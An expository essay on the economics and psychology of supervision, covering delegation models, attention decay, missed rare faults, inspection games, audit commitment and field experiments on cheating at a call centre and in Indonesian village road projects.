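The court in Kansas individually judged and punished the five lawyers who signed the Lexos papers, so, unlike the co-owners, they could not count on splitting the penalty. But each could still hope that a colleague had looked up the cases, and that alone reduces the value of checking. Supervisors with conflicting interests have more reason to check for themselves, because they cannot rely on each other's recommendations. In the Kansas case, people working for the other side found the false citations.

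### When a bad proposal can do great harm

All of these results assume that even a project the advisor would not have chosen is no worse for her than doing nothing. By approving it unread she may miss an opportunity, but she will not be worse off than if she had refused. The assumption may be roughly true of two respectable thesis topics, but it is plainly false of a warrant to search the wrong house.

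Suppose instead that she loses L from an unwanted project. An unread approval is then worth αB − (1 − α)L on average. With α at 0.6 and B at 1, this is positive as long as L is below 1.5. If L is 1, she still approves what she has not read, but overload now reduces her net payoff, from 0.287 to 0.167 when c rises from 2 to 8. The student still shows more initiative, but many of his extra proposals harm her.

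If L is above 1.5, she should refuse everything she does not understand. She then either chooses for herself or says no, so the student's knowledge never affects the decision and he has no reason to study the projects. Her net payoff is 0.25 when she has time and about 0.06 when she is overloaded. Refusing unread work protects her from disasters, but she loses most of the good ideas she would have got from him.

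Aghion and Tirole describe a less drastic policy for when the agent can prove what he knows. The supervisor rejects any proposal unless the agent shows that it is not harmful, and then approves it without studying it further. For instance, an advisor could insist on seeing the ethics committee's letter but leave the choice of seminars to the student. This works only if the advisor knows which dangers to ask about and can tell real proof from a formality.

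A supervisor with many agents may also earn a reputation for stepping in only when a proposal would do harm. She lets minor matters pass even when she knows she would have chosen differently, which encourages initiative. This differs from rubber-stamping because she has read the proposals.

In the supervisor's decision, L is only the harm that she bears herself. Suppose a bad project does 5 units of damage, of which she bears 1 and the university 4. Approving without reading is worth 0.2 to her, so she does it. If she had to bear the whole loss, it would be worth −1.4 and she would refuse. Similarly, when a judge approves a search without good grounds, most of the harm falls on the people whose home the police search. The judge may therefore use her own time sensibly and still approve far too many searches.

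### How attention runs down

The advisor in these examples decides once how much to read. In practice, many supervisors start out careful and become less attentive over months or years. Halac and Prat (2016) offer an explanation in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, where a manager builds up attention and then gradually loses it.

One of their examples is a chief operating officer who meets a division head regularly. Attending the meetings takes her little effort compared with learning enough about the division to recognise a good decision when she hears one. That understanding lasts for some time, but eventually other matters take her attention and she loses her grasp of the division's problems. The division head cannot directly see that she has lost it.

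In the model, the worker chooses his effort a at a cost of a²/2. While the manager understands his work, she recognises something good in it at an average rate of μa, so more effort brings more frequent recognition. If her understanding has lapsed, she never does. The reward, R, may be a bonus or simply the pleasure of having someone notice. If x is the probability that he gives to her still paying attention, his best effort is

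a = μRx.

Each time she recognises his work, he knows that she is paying attention and x returns to 1. If no further recognition follows, x falls, and his effort falls with it, because her understanding may have lapsed since, and the longer he works well without a response, the more he suspects that it has.

The manager can invest in restoring her understanding, but at first she has little reason to. A worker who has just received recognition is still working hard, and more recognition would not raise his effort much. She begins to invest only after he has gone a certain time without recognition, and even then only with some probability.

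The supervisor will not restore her attention every time it lapses. If the worker were sure that she would, he would work equally hard whether or not she had done so, and she could save herself the trouble. So he must have some doubt about whether she is paying attention, and he works less hard because of it.

As the worker's effort falls, the manager also has less good work to recognise, so even renewed attention may go unrewarded for a long time. She remains willing to invest only because she has more and more to gain from restoring the worker's full effort. Her investment rises for a while and then declines too, and they become less and less likely to return to their old relationship.

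The neglected student in Aghion and Tirole works harder because he expects to get his own way, but the neglected worker in this model slackens because he expects nobody to notice good work. Many real agents probably want both to get their own way and to have their good work noticed. A doctoral student may enjoy choosing his own topic and still lose heart if his advisor never comments on a good chapter.

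The result changes when the manager mainly notices bad work. Lower effort then produces more faults for her to find, which makes attention more worthwhile. Halac and Prat show that effort falls for a time but levels off once she starts investing in attention. Their finding of continuing decline therefore describes mentoring better than signing off documents, where the supervisor mostly looks for mistakes. The finding is also theoretical. The basic model assumes a worker who thinks only about the present, although their numerical solution for one who plans ahead shows the same pattern, with more effort and investment.

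### Why rare faults are easy to miss

Supervisors who look for mistakes have a different problem, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in images cluttered with other objects. Each image stayed on the screen until the person answered, so nobody had to hurry.

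| Share of images containing a tool | Share of those tools that people missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that an image contained none. They still looked at every image, which in a planted-error test would be an audit probability of 100%, but their detection rate fell from 93% to 70%.

Some of these misses may have been mistaken keypresses. After hundreds of images without a tool, people may press the "absent" key out of habit, and participants in a later experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct the previous answer. This explanation is less convincing for professionals who write a considered report on each case.

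In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with a visible cancer and 50 without into the normal work of fourteen specialist radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case as a test. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

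The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory and the other eight were each found by at least one, so the cancers were evidently visible. The readers raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27%, compared with 20% in the clinic), though that difference could be due to chance.

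The laboratory cases included a higher share of cancers than those in the clinic, and the readers also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because people should if anything try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. That is plausible but not certain, since people who know they are being tested may take extra care. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

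Supervisors may be even more likely to miss extremely rare faults. Stephen Mitroff and a colleague studied a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor may therefore catch the usual mistakes in a document and still miss an unusual one.

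Psychologists distinguish between how well a person can tell a target from its surroundings and how much evidence she needs before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity mainly increases the amount of evidence people need. They became much more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell the difference. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

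The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Many supervisors get no such feedback, and Caruso and colleagues think laboratory results may exaggerate the effect in jobs without it. But a supervisor who signs hundreds of documents and hears no complaints may take the silence as confirmation that she was right each time.

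People do not seem to overcome the effect just by looking for longer or more thoroughly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at and making them wait before answering.

These experiments used pictures, and reading a legal brief or an ethics form may be different. They also concern faults that are visible to someone who looks, unlike the invented case in the Lexos brief. They are most relevant to mistakes such as a wrong figure in an affidavit or a missing course on a student's form.

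A supervisor can reasonably require more evidence of a fault when faults are rare. Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd turn of phrase, appears in 80% of faulty documents and 5% of sound ones. If half of all documents are faulty, a document with the warning sign has a 94% chance of being faulty. If only one in a hundred is faulty, the chance is about 14%. A supervisor who queries every document with the sign will then be wrong about six times out of seven. Querying them all makes sense only if missing a fault is more than about six times as bad for her as making a needless query.

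## How much checking is worth its cost?

Aghion and Tirole's student and advisor could reasonably disagree about which project was better. In other reviews, both sides know what counts as wrong. An associate who cites a case without looking it up has skipped a necessary step, and a student who claims an ethical clearance he never sought has lied. The supervisor doesn't need to protect anyone's initiative in these cases. She wants to prevent the wrong with as little effort as she can, so she has to decide how often to check and what should happen to anyone she catches.

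### Rare checks and heavy penalties

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate. His answer was usually more than none, because police, courts and prisons cost money. He looked for the chance of conviction and the size of penalty that would minimise the total of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them.

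Suppose offenders care only about the expected penalty, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the penalty. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 then deters them as much as a 1% chance of losing $100,000, but it requires the authorities to catch ten times as many offenders. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely heavily.

Becker saw reasons not to go this far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high. People with experience of the courts also tend to think offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. If they are right, lowering the chance and raising the penalty in the same proportion will lead to more offences.

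Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, found another way to save on checks by letting the agent's own report determine when they happen. Costly state verification means that one party knows the outcome and the other can learn it only through an expensive audit. For example, a firm borrows money for a project whose return only the firm can see. If audits cannot be random, the best contract has the firm repay a fixed sum, and the lender audits only if the firm says it cannot pay. Ordinary debt works roughly like this. An employer can save on checks in the same way by paying a flat travel allowance and asking for receipts only from people who claim more.

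Townsend then showed that auditing every report of bad news can be wasteful too. Suppose the project returns either $1,000 or $200, and the owner owes $400 if it goes well and the whole $200 if it goes badly. If he lied about a good result, he would keep $800 instead of $600. If an audit would expose the lie and leave him with nothing, a one-in-four chance of an audit is enough to remove the temptation, since 0.75 × 800 = 600. A smaller chance is enough if the owner dislikes risk.

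Becker and Townsend both assumed that whoever sets the probability of a check will keep to it. Townsend imagined a machine, known to both parties, that would select audits with the agreed probability. A partner in a law firm usually has no such machine, and she can decide not to check when she is busy.

### The inspection game

In an inspection game, the agent chooses whether to behave and the supervisor chooses whether to check. In the 1960s, game theorists first used these games to study arms-control treaties, and they later applied them to auditing, insurance and pollution (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

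Suppose an associate can save $100 worth of time (g) by not looking up the cases in a brief. If the partner catches him, he forfeits that gain and also loses $900 in bonus and standing (F). Reading a brief properly costs the partner $50 (c), and we assume for now that it always exposes the fault. If a faulty brief gets past her, she loses $5,000 (L). Each chooses without knowing what the other has done.

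| | Associate does the work | Associate cuts the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner reads the brief | She loses $50; he gains nothing | She loses $50; he loses $900 |
| Partner signs it unread | Neither gains or loses | She loses $5,000; he gains $100 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If she always read, he would always do the work, and she would waste $50 each time. If she then stopped reading, he would start cutting corners, and she would want to read again. In the only equilibrium, each chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change.

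If she reads with probability q, cutting the corner brings him (1 − q)g − qF on average, while doing the work brings him nothing. The two are equal when

q = g/(g + F) = 100/1,000 = 10%.

If he cuts the corner with probability x, signing unread costs her xL on average, while reading costs her c. These are equal when

x = c/L = 50/5,000 = 1%.

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that the same rates can emerge without anyone deliberately choosing at random. This can happen among many people whose stakes differ slightly, or among people who switch to whichever option has been giving them better results.

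Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, used the game to calculate how often inspectors should check tickets on Munich's public transport. A passenger who does not pay saves the fare and risks the fine, so the equilibrium chance of a check is the fare divided by the fine. (The fine corresponds to g + F, because a passenger who is caught has still saved the fare.) Munich's figures roughly fitted this formula. In equilibrium, the fines should also just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus thought regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and the inspectors took too little account of differences in how people travel.

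### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

In equilibrium, each person's stakes determine how the other behaves. If the law firm raises F from $900 to $1,900, the partner reads only 100/2,000, or 5%, of briefs, and the associate still cuts corners 1% of the time. If L doubles to $10,000 instead, the partner still reads 10% of briefs, but the associate cuts corners only 0.5% of the time.

At first, the heavier penalty probably makes associates more careful, as the firm wanted. But the partner then finds fewer faults, so reading is no longer worth $50 to her and she does less of it. Associates then start cutting corners again, until faults are common enough to make reading worthwhile. That happens at a fault rate of 1%, because this figure depends only on what reading costs her and what it saves her. When L is larger, reading is worthwhile even if faults are rarer, so the fault rate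 has to fall further before she reads less.

Tsebelis called treating another person's behaviour like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The chance of rain does not depend on who goes out without an umbrella, but police patrols respond to how people drive, so a driver cannot take them as given. Tsebelis said that Becker and other economists who study crime made this mistake. He found that rewards for good behaviour, like penalties, lead to less enforcement and leave the rate of violations unchanged.

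The heavier penalty does not help the partner either. In equilibrium, reading and not reading cost her the same on average, so her average cost is $50 per brief whatever F is. When F is $900, she spends $5 of this on reading and loses $45 to faults in briefs she signed unread. When F is $1,900, she spends $2.50 on reading and loses $47.50 to faults.

In experiments, people follow this logic only partly. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment with 196 people in Leipzig. Half could steal money from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect the potential thieves. In theory, raising the penalty for theft from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft also fell.

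Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory on 200 people by giving inspectors a stronger incentive to inspect. The theory predicts that, in equilibrium, theft will fall and inspections will stay the same. Theft did fall, but inspections rose.

Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters people because they are not fully strategic. The participants may also have had too little time to adjust, since each made only 15 decisions at each level of penalty. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that people learn slowly in such situations. A partner and an associate who work together for years have much longer to learn each other's habits. A heavier penalty will probably reduce cheating somewhat, but by less than Becker's reasoning implies, because supervisors will check less.

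### The value of a promise

Suppose the partner announces that she will read 10.1% of briefs, chosen at random, and the associate believes her. Cutting corners would earn him 0.899 × $100 − 0.101 × $900 = −$1 on average, so he does the work. She reads almost exactly as often as she did in equilibrium, but her average cost per brief falls from $50 to about $5, all of it spent on reading, because she no longer loses anything to faults. He is no worse off, because on average he gained nothing from cutting corners before.

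Her announcement is a commitment, a binding promise to check at a stated rate. Building on Maschler's work from the 1960s, von Stengel proved in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) that commitment helps the inspector in any game of this shape if, at the promised rate, she prefers good behaviour to bad.

Commitment also makes heavy penalties useful again. If F is $1,900 and the partner can commit to a reading rate, she needs to read only slightly more than 5% of briefs, at an average cost of about $2.50 per brief, and nobody cheats. Much of the disagreement between Becker and Tsebelis depends on whether the authority can commit. Becker's advice suits a tax office that fixes its audit rate for the year and keeps to it, while Tsebelis's warning is more relevant to a partner who decides each afternoon whether to read.

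Once every associate does the work, she spends $50 on each brief she reads and learns nothing from it. On any given day she would do better to sign without reading, and associates who understand this will not believe her promise to read. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has the opposite problem, because nobody would believe her promise not to look.

A partner's promise to check briefs at random is easier to believe if other people can see whether she keeps it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector uses a roulette wheel or similar device to decide when to inspect, so anyone can verify the probability. A law firm could choose the briefs by lot in front of the associates, though somebody would still have to make sure the partner read them.

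She should also decide at random, separately for each brief, whether to check it. If associates know that she makes ten checks a month and can count them, they can safely cut corners after the tenth. Von Stengel studied an inspector with a fixed number of visits that the other side can observe. Even when the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, the other side behaves well only until she has used up her visits.

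Another solution is to give the job to somebody with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considered a government that cannot bind itself to a detailed policy on tax audits. They showed that it can do as well as a government that can bind itself, by leaving the policy to a manager and rewarding her according to a few overall figures.

A principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing needs another reason to audit when the time comes. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) analyses contracts that provide such a reason and finds that they lead to more frequent audits than contracts with commitment. *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (Pollrich, 2015), a preliminary paper, argues that without commitment, the largest possible penalty and a perfectly accurate audit are not always best. Milder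 penalties and less accurate audits can make it easier to motivate the principal to audit, perhaps because they leave more wrongdoing for her to find.

### When the supervisor reads and misses the fault

So far, the partner has found every fault in the briefs she reads. Suppose instead that her detection rate is d. The chance of catching an associate who cuts a corner is then qd, and the audit probability she needs in order to deter him becomes

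q = g/(d(g + F)).

| Detection rate | Share of briefs she must read | Cost of reading, per brief signed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | $5 |
| 70% | 14% | $7 |
| 50% | 20% | $10 |
| 20% | 50% | $25 |
| 10% | 100% | $50 |
| Below 10% | Even reading all of them is not enough | – |

*At exactly these shares the associate is indifferent, so she must read slightly more to deter him. At a detection rate of 10% she cannot.*

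The 70% row roughly matches the rate at which Evans and colleagues' radiologists found cancers in the clinic, so checking can still deter the associate despite an ordinary amount of human error. It no longer deters him when the detection rate is very low. Suppose d is 5% and the partner reads every brief. The associate still gains 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900, or $50 on average, by cutting the corner, so he always does it. The partner has good reason to keep reading, because each reading costs her $50 and saves her $250 on average. Her colleagues would think her extremely diligent, yet 95% of the faulty briefs go out with her signature.

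A low detection rate costs her even more when she cannot commit to reading a set share of briefs. If d is 20%, reading is worthwhile for her only if at least 5% of briefs are faulty. In equilibrium she loses an average of $250 per brief, compared with about $25 if she could commit to reading slightly more than half of them.

Cooper's reading of the Lexos papers had almost no chance of catching invented cases. Spending $5 on a quick look at every brief costs a partner the same as properly checking one brief in ten. The quick look deters associates as well as the proper checks do only if it catches at least a tenth of the faults.

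False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest agents suffer from them too. Suppose that one in twenty readings of a sound brief leads to an accusation that costs the associate $400 before he clears his name. Doing the work properly then costs him an average of $20 whenever she reads. With a detection rate of 20%, she now has to read 56% of briefs instead of 50% to deter him. Even if she reads every brief, she needs a detection rate of 12% instead of 10%. Avenhaus pointed out that inspectors can partly choose which mistakes they make, since those who raise an alarm more readily catch more violations but also accuse more innocent people.

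### Limits of the model

These results depend on someone actually imposing the penalty. If an associate who is caught only has to do the work, F is zero and the partner would have to read every brief. If the firm punishes only half of those she catches, F is worth $450 on average and the required reading rate rises from 10% to 18%. Becker noted that eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser crimes but that the authorities seldom carried it out. An employer can dismiss a careless associate but can rarely do much more, and it is unclear what an AI system would have to lose.

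A single detection rate can also be misleading, because agents can choose where to save effort. A partner may find 90% of wrong figures but only 5% of invented cases. With the same stakes as before, she can deter careless arithmetic but not invented cases, and an associate who knows her habits will save effort on the citations. She may not even know to look for invented cases, and then she cannot estimate how many she misses. Where there is no agreed standard, an overseer may see exactly what the agent has done and still have nothing to punish, as with the student who proposes three lenient examiners.

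Many faults are accidental. An associate who misreads a date has not weighed $100 against $900, and a larger penalty will help only if it makes him more careful in general. Becker also expected people who act on impulse to respond less to penalties. If all faults were honest errors, the partner could ignore deterrence and ask only whether reading pays for itself. If reading catches every error, she should read every brief when more than 1% of them contain an error that would cost her $5,000, and none when fewer do.

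Honest errors can make her promise to check more credible. If 3% of briefs contain one, reading a brief saves her at least $150 on average and costs her $50. It is then in her own interest to read them all, and she will catch any associate who cuts corners. If only 0.4% contain one, honest errors alone don't give her enough reason to read, and in equilibrium associates add enough deliberate faults to bring the total up to about 1%. Training that halved the honest errors would then not lower the total if everyone were fully strategic, because associates would cut more corners until it was back at 1%.

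## What do agents do when they expect not to be checked?

The associate in the inspection game cuts corners whenever he expects to gain from it, but real agents vary more. Two field experiments, one at an American telephone fundraising company and one in Indonesian villages, changed the chance of being checked and measured how much people cheated.

### Invented pledges at a call centre

In 1994 the fundraising company had callers at 16 sites who asked the public for donations to large non-profits. They earned a basic wage, plus a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus before the donors' money arrived, and its computers could not trace an unpaid pledge back to the caller, so a caller could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made.

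To discourage this, head office phoned back some of the supposed donors within hours. If a donor denied the pledge, the company deducted it from the caller's bonus and told him and his supervisor at the end of the week. It rarely took further action, because some donors do change their minds. But a caller with unusually many bad calls could lose his job. Each call-back cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to make as few as he safely could.

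Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, analysed the company's attempt to find out how few call-backs it needed. Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had lowered the call-back rate at every site from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. In June it cut the rate to 5% at twelve sites. At the other four it raised the true rate to 25% but passed on only some of the results, so the rate seemed to be zero at one site and 2%, 5% and 10% at the others. The company assigned these apparent rates at random and changed three of them after eight weeks. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the test. Because the true rate at these four sites was high, the company could measure cheating well even where callers had no sign that anyone was checking.

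The researchers counted a bad call as suspicious if the number was disconnected, the person denied pledging, or the person had only wanted information. On average, there were about two suspicious calls for every 100 verified pledges.

| Call-back rate that callers experienced | Extra suspicious calls per 100 verified pledges, compared with a 25% rate |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
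| 2% | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 |

*Estimates for all 16 sites. The differences at 15% and 10% could be due to chance.*

Cutting the rate of checks from 25% to 10% made little difference, but removing visible checks more than doubled the usual number of suspicious calls. The figure for 2% does not fit this pattern, though it comes from only two sites over a few weeks.

Callers at the site without visible checks seem to have noticed their absence quickly. At a 10% rate, a caller who invented four pledges a week would have about a one-in-four chance of losing none in a given week, so he could infer little from one such week. But if three such callers compared notes and none had lost a pledge, they would have good reason to suspect that the checks had stopped, since the chance of that at a 10% rate is under 2%.

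### Who took advantage

At the site with no visible checks, most of the callers whom the researchers could follow (23 of 39) did not have more suspicious calls in the second week of the test than in the first. The other 16 did, but some of those increases were probably ordinary variation, because 9 of 27 callers also had more suspicious calls at the site where the apparent rate of checking stayed at 10%.

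Better evidence comes from what callers did after getting away with a suspicious call. Each suspicious call that the company found but did not report was associated with about 1.3 suspicious calls by the same person in the following week. Habitual cheats would produce some of this pattern without changing their behaviour, but suspicious calls that the company did report had no such association. Nagin and colleagues also used the randomly assigned rates to isolate the effect of weaker checking, compared each caller with himself in other weeks, and still found an increase of about 0.7.

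Misconduct was concentrated in a small group. In a typical week the median caller had almost no suspicious calls, while a caller at the 95th percentile had about three to ten among the quarter of pledges that the company checked. The inspection game would not predict so much honesty, because callers usually lost only the false pledge when the company caught them. Fear of dismissal may explain some of the restraint, but many callers evidently did not want to cheat.

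Just before the test, about 155 callers had answered survey questions on whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Each unreported suspicious call was followed by 0.89 more suspicious calls the next week among callers with a favourable view of the company, and by 1.60 more among those with an unfavourable view.

This does not prove that fair treatment makes people honest. All the callers worked for the same company, so those who felt fairly treated may have been conscientious people who were also inclined to think well of an employer. The comparison also lacks the safeguard against habitual cheating that the 0.7 estimate has. Still, fear of losing a good job probably does not explain the difference. If it did, callers who thought they would struggle to find an equivalent job should have been more cautious, but they responded more strongly than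 the others (1.31 compared with 0.73). Nagin and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that some of these callers knew they had poor self-control and expected it to harm their prospects.

*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) reports a later call-centre experiment that varied how workers were paid, covering more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Workers were more productive when their pay depended on outperforming colleagues than when they earned a fixed wage, but the competitive pay also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. Adding an unexpected bonus substantially reduced this misconduct. An employer can therefore influence how much people cheat without checking them more often, though a bonus that workers come to expect might not have the same effect.

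The company in the first experiment paid little more than its workers could earn elsewhere, and many soon left. Its callers spoke to each donor once and had little connection with the charities. A law firm or a university department may have more people who would do the work properly unwatched. But the supervisor still has to worry about the minority who wouldn't, and a low average fault rate can hide them.

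### Auditing village roads

The Indonesian experiment began with a much higher level of misconduct. A national programme funded by a World Bank loan gave villages grants averaging about $8,900, mostly to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. Elected village teams bought the materials and hired the workers. They could steal by billing for materials that never arrived, or for work that villagers had done without pay. The government's audit agency inspected about 4% of projects.

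In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) raised the probability of an audit to 100% for 283 of 608 villages in Java, chosen at random by subdistrict. His staff announced the audits after the budgets were fixed but before construction began. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction. They audited all 283 villages after the work was finished and read their findings at public meetings.

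To measure theft, Olken compared the amount officials said they had spent on each village road with an estimate of what it had actually cost. Engineers dug ten square holes, each 40 centimetres across, in every road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about local prices, and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost when none is stolen.

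In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. This 8.5-percentage-point reduction is fairly uncertain for the roads alone, and one version of the analysis puts it at 4.8 points. The estimates are more consistent, at about nine points, when culverts, retaining walls and similar works are included. Villages that had already received an audit visit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs, which suggests that less money went missing because villages expected an audit, not because auditors corrected problems.

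Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but most of the findings concerned procedure. Half of the villages had not kept the daily spending ledger correctly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Such findings are embarrassing but do not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the chance of a serious penalty remained low. Where the village head faced an election within two years, audits reduced the estimated missing share to about 6%, presumably because he could lose his job over public findings.

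The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs, so some of the misconduct may have moved to hiring. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were about eight percentage points more likely to work on the project for pay than in other villages, and relatives of the project head about 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of the households surveyed had someone working on the project. Officials may have given jobs to relatives as a substitute for stealing money, or because they expected an audit and wanted workers they trusted. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because people with many other social ties in the village did not gain jobs in the same way, but he does not consider the question settled.

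An expected audit may also have made other people less watchful. In some villages, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. On average this had little effect on missing spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyzes the experiment and finds that the villagers' involvement had a large effect where no audit was planned and none where one was. Villagers who expected professionals to inspect the road perhaps saw less reason to question the officials. A supervisor deciding whether to add a check should therefore ask who else is checking and whether they would continue if the check were added.

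Despite these limits, the audits seem to have been worth their cost. Each audit cost the government about $335 and took about $31 worth of villagers' time, while theft fell by about $468 per village. Olken thought a lower audit probability, perhaps 25% or 50%, might give even better value, but his experiment did not test one.

### When the supervisor checks only what is easy to see

The possible move from theft to jobs for relatives involves misconduct, but a similar problem can arise when nobody is dishonest. An agent who works harder on one part of a job often has less time for another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, used this to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to rewards. If the measure covers only part of the job, rewarding it can draw effort away from the rest.

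Suppose an associate is willing to spend ten hours on a brief and does not care how he divides them. The partner wants him to spend two hours on formatting and eight on looking up the cases. If nobody checks either task, he has no reason to divide his time differently. Each hour on the cases prevents $400 of expected harm to the client, while each hour of formatting after the second prevents $50.

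Now suppose the partner starts checking the format of every brief. She praises neat ones, and he values the praise at $30 for each extra hour he spends on formatting, up to a total of five hours. He won't work more than ten hours overall, because he values the leisure he would give up at more than $30 an hour. But he loses nothing by moving time from the cases to the formatting, because she never looks up the cases, so he moves three hours. The client gains $150 from better formatting and loses $1,200 from weaker research, but the partner sees only that his briefs have improved.

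She would have done better to check nothing, even if checking had taken her no time. A stronger reward for formatting would not help either. She could reward research equally only if she were willing to look up some of the cases.

This result depends on the associate doing some research without any reward, and on the two tasks competing for his time. If he would otherwise do nothing, the formatting check at least produces a neat brief. If he has to open each case to format its citation, a strict check may improve his research as well. The call-centre company had a similar problem because it wanted callers both to win pledges and to report them honestly. Nagin and colleagues point out that a larger bonus encourages callers to win pledges but discourages honest reporting, so a company that cannot rely on its callers' honesty should pay a smaller bonus than it otherwise would.

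Many reviewers check format because they can check it quickly and defend their objections. An advisor can see at once that a student has left a box empty, but she needs much longer to judge whether his proposed examiners are suitable. If she returns only incomplete forms, her students will learn to fill in every box, but they will have no reason to think harder about their choice of examiners and may think about it less.

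Format can still be useful evidence of substance. In the audited Indonesian villages, a paperwork score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.5 percentage points less missing spending. The auditors' scores for the road's physical condition had no clear relationship with missing spending. Careful record-keepers may have been more honest, or good records may have made theft harder. But the relationship would probably weaken if officials learned that auditors looked only at the paperwork, because dishonest officials could then focus on producing good receipts.

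### When control lowers effort

Checking can also reduce the effort agents put into what the supervisor wants, if they take it as an insult. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with a game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to require a small minimum. Agents stated how much they would give in each case. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

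| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The two lower minimums reduced the average gift, because they raised selfish agents' gifts only a little and led generous agents to give less. The highest minimum raised the average. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. In another version, the rules of the experiment, rather than the principal, set the 10-point minimum, and agents gave considerably more than when a principal had chosen it. They seem to have objected to the principal's decision more than to the limit itself.

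Later attempts to repeat the experiment found a weaker reaction to control. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported running the 5-point and 10-point versions four more times, with 476 students in all. Some agents again gave less under control, but the losses were mostly small and usually did not outweigh what the principal gained by controlling selfish agents. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that some people resent control, but it does not reliably show that control usually leaves the principal worse off.

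The game also differs from most professional review because its minimum worked perfectly without inspection, and anything above it was a gift. An associate who looks up his cases is doing his job, so he may not see a partner's checking as a rejection of his generosity.

### Which effect is larger?

A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a share s of agents contribute nothing unless someone makes them, and control gets m out of each of them. The others contribute willingly but give k less when controlled. Control raises the average contribution if

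sm > (1 − s)k.

If control gains 10 from each selfish agent (m) and loses 10 from each of the others (k), it helps only when more than half of the agents are selfish. If m is 20 and k is still 10, it helps when more than a third are. A check that misses most faults has a small m, but agents may resent it as much as a thorough one.

It is not surprising that the audits helped in the Indonesian villages. More than a quarter of the money was missing under the old system, so there was much to gain from deterrence. A national agency ran the audits under a rule that applied to whole subdistricts, so no official had reason to think that the auditors had singled him out.

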